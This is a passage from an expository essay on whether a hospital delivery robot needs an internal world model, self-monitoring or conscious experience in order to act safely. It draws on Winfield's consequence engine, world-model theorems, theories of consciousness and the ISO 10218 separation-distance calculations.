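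The roboticist Owen Holland, who worked on machine consciousness, brought the idea of an internal model into robotics. In 2009, he and Hugo Marques described a "functional imagination", in which a robot simulates alternative sequences of movements, finds the one that best achieves a goal such as picking up an object, and then carries it out. Feedback from the real movement can correct the simulation. Winfield applies the same mechanism to safety. He notes that the models control engineers have long used usually describe only the machine and treat the environment as a source of disturbances, whereas his simulator includes the walls, holes and people.

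### A wall, a hole and four possible actions

Winfield's design adds four parts to an ordinary robot controller. An object tracker supplies the positions of nearby objects, and the speed and direction of those that move. A world model reproduces these objects in a simulator, and a robot model, run by a copy of the robot's own controller, reproduces the robot. The simulator runs each possible next action for a fixed time, records the result and resets. The fourth part, a consequence evaluator, then sends the controller a list of the safe actions, and the controller picks the one that best advances its task. Winfield argues that this addition cannot make the robot less safe, because it only removes options.

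In his first example, a thought experiment, a robot has a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It can stand still or move ahead left, straight ahead or ahead right.

| Action | Distance moved in simulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Collides with the wall |
| Ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision |

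The evaluator passes two safe actions, "ahead right" and "stand still", to the controller. The controller chooses "ahead right" because it almost certainly brings the robot closer to its destination.

In this example, the robot could choose the safest action without an internal model, although Winfield says it could not. With a range sensor for walls and a downward-pointing sensor for drops, it could block the left and forward moves by rule and go right. The model becomes more valuable when things move, since a gap that is free now may not be free in two seconds.

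Simulation also takes time. Winfield cites the humanoid ECCE-Robot, whose simulator ran at about a quarter of real speed in 2012 on a computer as powerful as an office workstation. At that speed, simulating two seconds ahead for each of four actions would take 32 seconds, and a visitor in the corridor would already have passed. A delivery robot has a simpler body and today's computers are faster, but the simulation must still finish in time for the robot to avoid the hazard.

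### When a person walks towards the hole

In the second example, a person is walking towards the hole, and the robot could get in her way. Winfield changes the simulator to score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and to score the outcome for the person as well as for the robot.

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |
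| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls into the hole |

If the evaluator used only the robot's own scores, it would recommend moving ahead left or standing still. Winfield adds a rule that puts the person's safety first. If every action leaves her equally safe, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for her. Moving ahead right scores 4 for her and every other action scores 10, so the robot moves ahead right, into her path.

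This rule gives the person's score absolute priority. If one action scored 0 for her but dropped the robot into the hole, and another scored 1 for her but left the robot unharmed, the robot would choose the first. Winfield compares the behaviour to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and doesn't claim that it would satisfy an ethicist.

The rule also relies heavily on the forecast. Perhaps the person has seen the hole and is about to stop. Suppose she falls in with probability $q$ if the robot stands still, and suppose the danger scores can be averaged like ordinary quantities. Standing still then has an expected danger of $10q$ for her, and a collision has a danger of 4. The collision is the better choice only if

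$$10q > 4, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > 0.4.$$

Winfield's simulator runs each action once and doesn't estimate how likely the predicted outcome is. A robot that treats every forecast as certain could knock over people who were never in danger.

The example makes a strong case for prediction, since a robot has to foresee a person's fall into a hole to prevent it. But if the robot stood still, the hole would cause the fall, not the robot's movement. If a safe robot is one that seldom causes harm, the robot that stands still is safe, and the example shows only that a robot needs a model to rescue people. A definition of safety that includes preventing harm from other causes requires much more prediction, and a hospital would have to decide whether it wants that from a robot that delivers meals.

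### The good regulator theorem

A thought experiment cannot show that every safe robot needs a model, so supporters of the argument sometimes appeal to mathematics. The most famous result comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their regulator could be an airport control tower, a brain or a hunter firing at a passing pheasant. It responds with an action $R$ to the state $S$ of the rest of the system, and the two together produce an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy,

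$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy of outcomes assigns one action to each state of the system. Suppose that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy responds to the same state with actions that sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more uneven and reduce the entropy, which contradicts the assumption. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the designer can keep one of them and delete the others. This leaves a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

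The title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests far more than their theorem proves. A robot with the two rules "brake if anything is within a metre" and "otherwise drive on" assigns one action to each state, so it contains a model in their sense, yet it predicts nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an internal model to reactive control. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that such a model could even assign the same action to every state.

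A robot's outcomes can have low entropy and still be unsafe. A robot that hits every visitor it meets produces the same outcome each time, so the entropy of its outcomes is zero. By this measure, it is a better regulator than a robot that avoids 99 visitors in 100, whose outcomes have an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model may then be trivial. This explains how researchers in artificial life could build many agents that seem to work without a model. Having a model in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish Winfield's robot from a simpler one.

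### Agents that cope with changed conditions

More recent theorems use a definition of a model that is harder for a simple rule to satisfy. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that an agent that keeps making good decisions after conditions change must have learned a causal model. Such a model describes which things influence which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody intervenes.

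Suppose a program uses a corridor camera to detect wet floors. During training, wet floors and yellow warning signs nearly always appeared together. Then a new cleaning firm starts leaving its signs out all day. A program that has learned only the correlation will report a wet floor all day too. If the program has a causal model in which wet floors lead cleaners to put out signs, but signs don't make floors wet, it can use information about the change to ignore the signs and check for shine instead.

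Richens and Everitt measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. They show that if regret stays below a limit $\delta$ under a large set of changes, which may affect any of the relevant variables, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. This holds in almost all environments that meet their conditions. The model's error is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. They assume that the agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes must have learned at least as much.

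The theorem does not cover the cases for which Winfield's argument needs it. It applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when the camera program's judgement leaves the floor as it was. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the agent therefore has no chain of consequences to reason through. A delivery robot that turns into a corridor makes people step aside, and its internal model is meant to predict such consequences. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to these cases but did not prove it.

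### Agents that can pursue many goals

A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers actions that have consequences. It describes what an agent must know to be able to achieve many different goals in the same environment.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent has at least two actions, always sees the true state and never chooses at random. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must stay the same over time. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the lift, then press the button", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at all goals up to some depth $n$ greater than one, which means that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

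The proof shows how to extract an agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely the hospital robot is to clip the wall when it takes a certain corner at full speed. She offers it two goals. The first is to take the corner 100 times and clip the wall at most $r$ times, and the second is to clip it more than $r$ times in the same number of turns. Each goal requires a different first move, so she can see which one the robot chooses. When $r$ is 0, a robot that knows it clips the wall one time in ten will choose the second goal. As she raises $r$, it switches to the first at about 10. She can work out the probability from this switching point, even if nobody can find it in the robot's program.

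If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat{p}$ is the value recovered from the robot's choices, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Take a robot that is at least 90 per cent as successful as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.1$) at all goals with up to 101 steps. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1, the error is at most

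$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{100 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.045.$$

The recovered probability must lie between about 0.055 and 0.145. The model becomes more accurate as the robot fails less often or can achieve longer goals.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. For an outcome that happens once in a thousand times, the same formula allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the outcome's probability. The robot could learn that the outcome never happens and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent needn't learn every improbable transition. But in a hospital, a child running out from behind a trolley is one of those transitions. The same robot would have to be competent at goals with nearly 9,000 steps for the theorem to guarantee an error of no more than half the true probability.

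An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. It needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If waiting carries a 1 per cent risk of collision and going carries 2 per cent, the robot should wait, and it should also wait if the risks are 10 and 20 per cent. An observer therefore can't tell from its behaviour which risks it faces. Winfield's robot also judges each possible next action by a single short simulation. If that simulation counts as one step, the theorem doesn't imply that his robot needs the model it has.

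Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the result may hold even when some of its assumptions don't, at least in an environment far simpler than a corridor.

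The assumption that the agent always sees the true state is especially unrealistic for a robot that can't see round corners. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. But the extended proof relies on goals without deadlines, which an agent can pursue by wandering at random. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes shows that an agent may need no knowledge of the underlying world if the goals refer only to what it observes, and warns that penalising slowness might make the theorem false. The hospital robot has limited sight and must deliver soup before it gets cold, so it isn't clear that the extension covers it.

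### From the theorems to a safe robot

To support Winfield's conclusion, these results would have to show that a robot must predict the consequences of its actions to act safely. They fall short of this in several ways.

In the 2025 theorem, the model is information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that this information is there, but they note that their proof doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. A trained reactive controller could satisfy the theorem without ever simulating anything. Winfield, by contrast, argues that robots should be designed to run a model and reject dangerous actions.

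The theorem also concerns the environment, so it yields a partial self-model only if the states include facts about the robot, such as its position or the condition of its brakes. It does not concern experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about the good regulator theorem, accepting that regulation requires models but denying that this implies anything about consciousness.

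These proofs hardly address safety. The goals in the 2025 theorem concern what should happen now, next or eventually, but not what should always happen, and a hospital mainly wants a robot that always avoids hitting people. A safe robot might also refuse to take the corner at full speed 100 times, and the experimenter would then learn nothing from it. The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also excludes irreversible events, such as a death.

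Above all, the theorem assumes an agent is competent at many goals, while a delivery robot may have only one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a related theorem for agents that are competent at a limited set of tasks, which yields a correspondingly partial model. This second theorem applies only to tasks with several stages.

The theorems lend some support to the premise about trial and error. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent would need a world model if it had to succeed at such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. But their experimental agents learned from records of random actions, and no hospital would let a robot act at random around patients to collect such records. Richens and colleagues also expect the openness and unpredictability of the real world to limit how accurate any learned model can be, even though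 that openness is why Winfield's robot needs a model.

A robot that can do many multi-step jobs well must contain a good deal of information about what its actions cause, so in practice a general-purpose hospital assistant needs a model. The theorems don't settle whether a slow robot with a single job needs a model.

### Brooks and the reactive alternative

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. According to Richens and colleagues, he argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from an agent's continual sensing and acting, without any explicit representation of the world.

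Relying on current sensor readings is attractive for the hospital robot because a scanner shows where the beds are now, while a stored model goes out of date when porters move them. Each new reading also corrects the last, so prediction errors don't accumulate. The robot also doesn't have to finish a simulation in time to act.

Sensors measure the present, so a robot that waits for a collision to show up in its readings reacts too late. How much this matters depends on speed. If the hospital robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, its stopping distance shrinks from 75 centimetres to about 8, and checking its sensors again may work as well as predicting what will happen. Safety methods based on stopping and keeping distance rely on this. They work less well if stopping is itself dangerous, or if the robot has to make progress through a crowd.

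Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model have become capable of a wide range of tasks, which largely supports Brooks. But they cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models, and their theorem implies that sufficiently general ones must. This is a serious objection to the hope that general intelligence can avoid learning how the world works. It is a weaker objection to Brooks's engineering advice, because an implicit model may need no separate simulator, and the objection doesn't apply to a simple reactive robot with one job.

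### Specialised machines that share what they know

Another way to resist the argument is to avoid building general agents. In *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues (2024) propose building many specialised systems that share awareness instead of one general intelligence. In their view, specialised systems are more reliable, use less energy and raise fewer ethical difficulties. The main remaining problem is how to coordinate these systems with each other and with people, and Deroy and colleagues argue that simple ways of sharing awareness can solve it without conscious machines. Meertens and colleagues add that systems with limited domains are easier to explain, monitor and regulate.

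In the hospital, a bed could transmit its position as a porter pushes it towards a corner, and the delivery robot would wait before the bed came into view. The bed's message would replace a difficult prediction, so the robot would need neither a model of how porters behave nor the ability to do a porter's job.

This proposal weakens the case for general world models, but the robot still needs awareness in the sense used by Meertens and colleagues, because it has to register the message, relate it to its own position and act on it. Sharing is also compatible with Winfield's design, since a consequence engine could use the bed's transmitted position as another input. However, sharing helps only with things that transmit. The child behind the trolley sends no signal, so the robot must either predict that somebody might run out or move slowly enough to stop when somebody does.

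## Whether the case extends to conscious experience

A robot that waits at a corner because a child might run out must register the trolley, predict what could happen and keep its brakes on. An engineer can specify all of this without mentioning experience. Yet several scientists connect such abilities to consciousness in people. If the connection also held for machines, a robot that must handle the unexpected might need to be conscious. Most of their arguments are about functions, such as sharing information between the parts of a system. Only an argument about experience itself could show that a safe robot needs more than operational awareness.

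### The driver and the fuel light

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) begins with a driver who notices that the fuel light is on. The driver can talk about the light, remember it and look for a petrol station. The car has detected the low fuel too, but the information goes no further than the light. The engine burns fuel as before, and the car passes petrol stations that may be on its navigation map.

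They call what the car lacks *global availability*, which means that a piece of information is available to the whole system for report, memory and action. They distinguish it from *self-monitoring*, which is a system's information about its own processing, such as how likely it is to be wrong. In their terminology, "consciousness" refers to these two kinds of computation, and everything else the brain computes is unconscious.

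The hospital robot whose planner never received the report about its weak brakes had the same problem as the car. Dehaene and colleagues argue that every animal and every autonomous AI system must pool its evidence and settle on one course of action. A thirsty elephant can walk straight to a water hole up to 50 kilometres away, which requires it to combine memory with its senses, choose a destination and stick to it. Bacteria may manage with competing reflexes, but Dehaene and colleagues argue that reflexes fail once an organism has to bridge a delay or resist a short-term urge for the sake of a longer plan.

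This argument gives engineers a reason to connect a robot's parts, but it doesn't imply that the robot needs anything beyond the connections, such as conscious experience. A delivery robot may not even need global availability, in which all the parts share information. One link from the fault detector to the planner solves the brake problem, and a fixed rule that "stop" overrides "go" settles most conflicts. Global availability becomes worthwhile when designers can't foresee which links will matter.

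Dehaene and colleagues also review how much the human brain does unconsciously. In one experiment, volunteers were shown a face for 50 milliseconds between patterns that made it invisible. They then recognised the same person faster, even from a different angle. In other experiments, invisible cues influenced the brain's control over holding back a movement. These effects tend to be small and short-lived. Still, a corridor robot must recognise people from any angle and cancel movements, and the human brain can do at least part of both without consciousness.

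Self-monitoring matters more directly for safety. Infants about 18 months old ask a parent for help mainly when they are likely to choose wrongly, and a robot would be safer if it likewise called a porter when it was likely to err. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes artificial agents built with a self-model that monitored their internal states. When the experimenters removed the self-model, the agents' confidence no longer matched their accuracy, but they performed their task about as well as before. A delivery robot with the same deficit would complete its rounds but fail to slow down where its person detector was unreliable. The experiment tested only one family of agents and didn't measure whether they experienced anything.

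### Learning new skills and imagining the future

In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) ask whether consciousness and intelligence are connected. They define intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills with little experience, prior knowledge or built-in advantage. They examine three theories of what consciousness does and conclude that each describes a function that helps with such learning.

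One theory of consciousness is the global workspace theory, which Dehaene and colleagues rely on. Another, information generation theory, holds that people are conscious of the output of a model in the brain, which can also produce scenes that aren't there, as in dreams. Part of the evidence for this theory comes from a person with brain damage who couldn't report seeing a mail slot but could post a letter through it, whatever its angle. The person failed when the experimenters took the slot out of sight before the attempt. Juliani and colleagues suggest that the person had lost the ability to maintain a model of the scene along with the conscious experience of it.

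A reactive robot is similarly limited, because it steers around a child it can see but loses track of one who has gone behind a trolley. The obvious remedy is to store the child's last position, which requires much less than consciousness.

Juliani and colleagues' own proposal is more ambitious. They want machines capable of *mental time travel*, which means imagining themselves in past or future events, across many possible places and ways of behaving. They distinguish this from *preplay*, the simulation of future events within a limited setting. Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a few next actions in the present corridor, is closer to preplay. A robot could therefore meet all of Winfield's requirements and still lack the ability that Juliani and colleagues expect to produce greater general intelligence. General intelligence in their sense also differs from safety, since a robot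 that learns to use an unfamiliar lift after one attempt may still trap somebody's foot in the door.

Juliani and colleagues state that their link between consciousness and intelligence "concerns exclusively access consciousness", in Block's sense. In their view, phenomenal consciousness, or experience, has no functional role by definition. They support this with David Chalmers's philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. But a definition can't settle whether experience does something in real brains, a question that Block left open. Juliani and colleagues themselves allow a slight possibility that it does, citing Mark Solms's suggestion that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience may affect how an animal evaluates its situation.

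### A model of one's own attention

The third theory Juliani and colleagues examine comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Signals in the brain compete for limited computing resources, and attention is the process by which some signals win. Graziano and Webb (2015) propose in *The attention schema theory* that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, an *attention schema*, just as it has a model of the body. When someone looks at an apple, attention supplies information about the apple, and the schema adds information about the person's attention to it.

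Suppose the hospital robot has one high-resolution camera that it must point at whatever matters most. With a model of its own attention, it could work out that it has been watching an oncoming bed for three seconds and hasn't checked the doorway. Without one, it might keep watching the bed. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano also holds that people use the same machinery to work out what others are aware of. A robot without it might therefore be bad at judging whether a visitor looking at her phone has noticed the robot.

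Either weakness could get someone hurt, so the theory gives a reason to build attention schemas into robots that work among people, but it doesn't show that safe robots need them. A robot with a scanner that covers every direction at once has less need to choose where to look, and a robot can slow down for everybody, whether or not they have seen it.

Graziano and Webb argue that the brain's attention schema, its model of its own attention, leads it to conclude that it has subjective experience. The improvement in control comes from having the model rather than from reaching that conclusion. If a robot's attention schema led it to a similar conclusion about itself, people could dispute whether the conclusion was true, but the robot would still turn its camera to the doorway.

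### Telling real threats from imagined ones

In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue that animals need experiential awareness but engineers can leave it out of machines. They define it as the ability to identify a here and now, which involves clearly distinguishing the present from the past and referring to oneself in one's model of the present. They take no position on whether this ability involves phenomenal experience.

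Their argument begins with early animals that only reacted to stimuli. Those that withdrew at once from harmful stimuli survived. About 200 million years ago, mammals developed a neocortex and with it the ability to simulate possible futures, perhaps only to decide where to place a limb on a branch. Evolution reused existing circuits for this. Recalling a picture still engages the visual cortex, and most people close their eyes to recall it vividly, so that what they see doesn't interfere.

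The old automatic reactions were still attached to these circuits, and they could start before any reasoning took place. An animal that imagined a predator might therefore go into a real fight-or-flight response. In Sritriratanarak and Garcia's notation, $s_t$ is the state of the animal's body at time $t$ and $a_r$ is an automatic reaction. The imagined threat lies in a possible future, but the reaction changes the body now, from $s_t$ to $a_r(s_t)$. Their solution is a switch $c$, controlled by the reasoning process, that blocks or dampens the reaction during simulation. In simplified form,

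$$s_t' = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } c \text{ blocks the reaction,}\\ a_r(s_t) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

To set the switch correctly, the animal must distinguish what is happening from what it is imagining. Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that animals need experiential awareness to reason this way. Machines did not inherit this awareness through evolution, so engineers could give them any degree of intelligence without it.

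The evidence for the biological half is indirect. People don't usually flinch at their own plans, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia think the most plausible explanation is a simple "tagging" rule that marks each item in the mind as able or unable to trigger reactions. They cite findings that brain activity differs between seeing and recalling, but these findings don't identify such a tag. The separation between imagination and reaction is also incomplete, since imagining a fall from a roof can make a person's palms sweat.

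### A robot that simulates with its live software

Engineers often build reflexes into robots, such as automatic braking. Suppose the hospital robot tests an action by feeding simulated laser readings into the same collision detector that it uses for real ones. Its designers might choose this to save computing power or to ensure that the simulation and the real robot behave identically. A simulated child would then trigger the real brakes, and if the robot mistook a real child for a simulated one, it would not brake.

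A switch like the one in Sritriratanarak and Garcia's model would be dangerous here. If the robot turned off automatic braking for half a second to run a simulation while moving at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 75 centimetres without protection, which equals its normal stopping distance. Labelling each reading as real or simulated is safer, because real readings can still reach the brakes during a simulation. Winfield's design also avoids the problem, by giving its simulator a separate copy of the controller.

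A robot that shares software between simulation and action needs a tag, or something that does the same job. Whether it therefore needs experiential awareness depends on whether tagging is enough to count as such awareness. Sritriratanarak and Garcia write that tagging performs the operational functions they attribute to experiential awareness. If performing those functions is enough, some robots do need experiential awareness, which can require as little as one extra bit per reading. If the here and now must also be felt, their argument doesn't show that robots or animals need experiential awareness, because a tag without the feeling would have stopped the Jurassic mammal from fleeing imaginary predators just as well.

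In their own model, machines also meet most of the definition's requirements. Every reasoning entity in the model, natural or artificial, distinguishes past percepts from present ones and represents itself in its picture of the world. A delivery robot needs to do both. It has to keep track of the fact that it detected the bed ten seconds ago and that the bed may have moved since, and it can't compute a clearance without its own position.

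Dehaene and colleagues treat *reality monitoring*, the ability to distinguish perceived from imagined things, as a form of self-monitoring, and report that researchers have linked its failure to hallucinations in schizophrenia. In Meertens and colleagues' terms, a robot that uses a tag to distinguish real from simulated events has a little metacognitive awareness, because it has information about its own processing and acts on it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia are right that a machine doesn't need whatever conscious experience might add beyond the tag's function. But they haven't shown that machines in general can do without the distinction between real and simulated events.

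### Would these functions bring experience with them?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a delivery robot would experience anything if it shared information between its parts, monitored its own errors, modeled its attention and labeled its simulations.

*Computational functionalism* is the view that the right computations are enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take a strong functionalist position in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They argue that being conscious of information simply means that it has entered the global workspace, and that machines could imitate all of this. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* similarly argues that a mathematical design called the Conscious Turing Machine would, as a whole, feel conscious, partly because its model of the world describes it as conscious and broadcasts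 that description to all its processors.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that if workspace theory is correct, some programs that add memory and planning to a language model are already conscious or could easily become so. Not everyone who follows the argument accepts this conclusion, and readers who find it implausible have reason to count that as evidence against the theory.

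Biological views deny that computation is enough for conscious experience. Meertens and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Block proposed a "meat condition", the possibility that experience requires something biological below the level of computation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness is, and will probably remain, unique to living systems. On such a view, a machine could have the same functions as an animal without experiencing anything.

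This disagreement won't end soon. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth (2026), built a statistical model to estimate the probability that a system is conscious. For current language models, the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 0.793, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and which kinds of theory they weighted most heavily. They present these figures to illustrate how much the assumptions matter, not as an established range.

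Whether the delivery robot is conscious matters as little to the hospital as it did for Block's imaginary robot without experience, because the same tests would reveal its faults either way. Dehaene and Naccache might credit the delivery robot with some degree of consciousness, Seth would probably credit it with none, and Block would ask what it is made of.

Beliefs about whether robots are conscious could still affect safety indirectly. Chandaria and colleagues warn that if people granted political rights to AI systems, laws might forbid intrusive monitoring or deceptive testing, making it harder to check that the systems behave safely. Meertens and colleagues cite evidence that believing a system is conscious affects how willing people are to trust it. Neither effect changes what a robot needs in order to avoid hitting people.

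### What would count as an exception

The answer would change if somebody showed that a robot can't acquire some safety-relevant ability without conscious experience. Research on people suggests a few candidates.

Dehaene and Naccache discuss conditioning experiments, in which an animal or person learns that one stimulus predicts another. People can learn the connection without conscious access to it if the two stimuli overlap in time, but they need conscious access if a gap of one or two seconds separates them. A robot faces a comparable gap when a child disappears behind a trolley and comes out at the other end two seconds later. But a tracking program can bridge it by storing the child's last position and speed, and few people would call those stored numbers conscious. The human result therefore doesn't show that every system must bridge the gap the way human brains do.

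Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment on holding back an obvious response, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, using the company's language model Claude. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. The experimenters removed the internal representation of "France" from an early part of what they regard as the model's workspace. Claude could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when told to name a different country.

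A delivery robot needs similar restraint when a gap in the crowd is clear but leads past an emergency exit. The experiment is evidence that deliberate avoidance depended on a particular representation in Claude. It doesn't show whether experience was involved, and Dehaene and Naccache expect critics to raise this objection. They reply that the puzzle of experience will disappear once scientists can explain the processing in enough detail. If they are right, there can be no exception of this kind, because experience is just the processing that engineers would have to build anyway.

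Chandaria and colleagues come closest to giving a reason why safe robots might need conscious experience. They speculate that phenomenal awareness may be the mechanism by which organisms monitor and control their own thinking, "or at least the computational signature" of it. A robot that can't tell when its perception is unreliable is dangerous, so if only experience made self-monitoring possible, safe robots might need experience. However, Chandaria and colleagues are trying to explain why consciousness and intelligence seem to go together in animals, and they don't claim that a machine without experience must fail. They also argue that unfamiliar situations make self-monitoring necessary, whatever one believes about consciousness.

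To show that safe action requires conscious experience, researchers would have to specify an ability that safety depends on, then show that machines without experience fail to acquire it, however engineers build them. They would also need a test for experience that doesn't rely on that ability, and rival theories of consciousness don't agree on one. Some evidence already suggests that self-monitoring doesn't require experience. The agents in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* judged their own reliability using an ordinary software component, and lost this ability when the experimenters removed it. Anyone who holds that self-monitoring requires experience must either attribute experience to those small programs or explain why what they did isn't self-monitoring.

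## Safety by stopping, keeping distance and limiting force

A typical welding robot in a car factory cannot tell a worker from a pallet. It works behind a fence, and an *interlock*, a switch on the gate, stops the arm when the gate opens, whatever opened it. The robot has hardly any awareness, yet it welds all day while the fence keeps people out of its reach. This example shows that awareness is not necessary for safety in principle, nor in practice for welding in a cage.

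Where fences can't separate robots from people, as in hospital corridors, engineers limit how close a moving robot may come to a person or how hard it may hit one.

### The standards for industrial robots

The main safety rules for factory robots are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into working installations. ISO (2025) issued the current edition of Part 2, which replaces one from 2011, together with a new Part 1.

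Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed four ways for people to work alongside a robot but didn't explain how to implement them. The robot can stand still while a person is in its workspace, let the person guide it by hand, keep a protective distance, or limit the force of any contact. ISO (2016) later provided the details in a supplementary technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

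ISO says the 2025 edition incorporates "most of the requirements" of this specification, although Hartmann and colleagues write that the edition fully absorbed it. ISO has not withdrawn the specification, and in June 2026 its catalogue still listed it as published but due for revision. Work on a successor began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The successor's first part will cover the forces and pressures that human bodies can tolerate.

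ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge is dangerous when holding a knife. Safety in this sense depends on the whole installation, so a fence or a soft tool can make up for what the robot fails to detect.

The hospital robot falls outside ISO 10218, which excludes healthcare, places open to the public and the hazards of moving on a mobile platform. The robot's designers can still use the standard's methods, as long as they check the assumptions behind them.

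### Speed and separation monitoring

Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot must stop before a person can reach it. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) assign the monitoring to external observer systems in the work area, so the robot need not carry the sensors itself.

If the robot brakes at a constant rate, engineers can calculate the protective distance as

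$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time $T_r$ runs from detection until the brakes act. The robot then brakes with deceleration $a$ and takes a time $T_s = v_r/a$ to stop. The margin $C$ allows for sensor error and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it.

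If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Take a robot that travels at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs half a second to stop, so before any margin the distance in metres is

$$1.6 \times 0.6 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + \frac{1.0^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.31.$$

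Nearly three quarters of this distance comes from the person's movement. Better brakes shorten that part too, because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops.

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the braking figures. In the survey's example, a UR10e industrial arm moving at 5 metres per second needs a distance of 23.6 centimetres, without the margins for the person's position and for intrusion. This assumes that the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 centimetres. But steady braking from that speed to rest in 100 milliseconds takes 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 44 centimetres.

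The protective distance grows faster than the speed because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The table uses the same reaction time and brakes as before. Its last column gives the chance that nobody is within the protective distance on any side of the robot in the hospital's entrance hall at visiting time. The calculation assumes that people are scattered at random, with an average of one per four square metres, and ignores the robot's own width.

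| Robot's speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking distance | Total | Chance of a clear space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.67 m | 70% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 1.31 m | 26% |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.15 m | 0.56 m | 2.07 m | 3% |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.76 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.96 m | 0.1% |

The robot would almost never have enough room at 1.5 metres per second. It usually would at 0.5 metres per second, but a 300-metre round would then take ten minutes instead of three minutes and twenty seconds.

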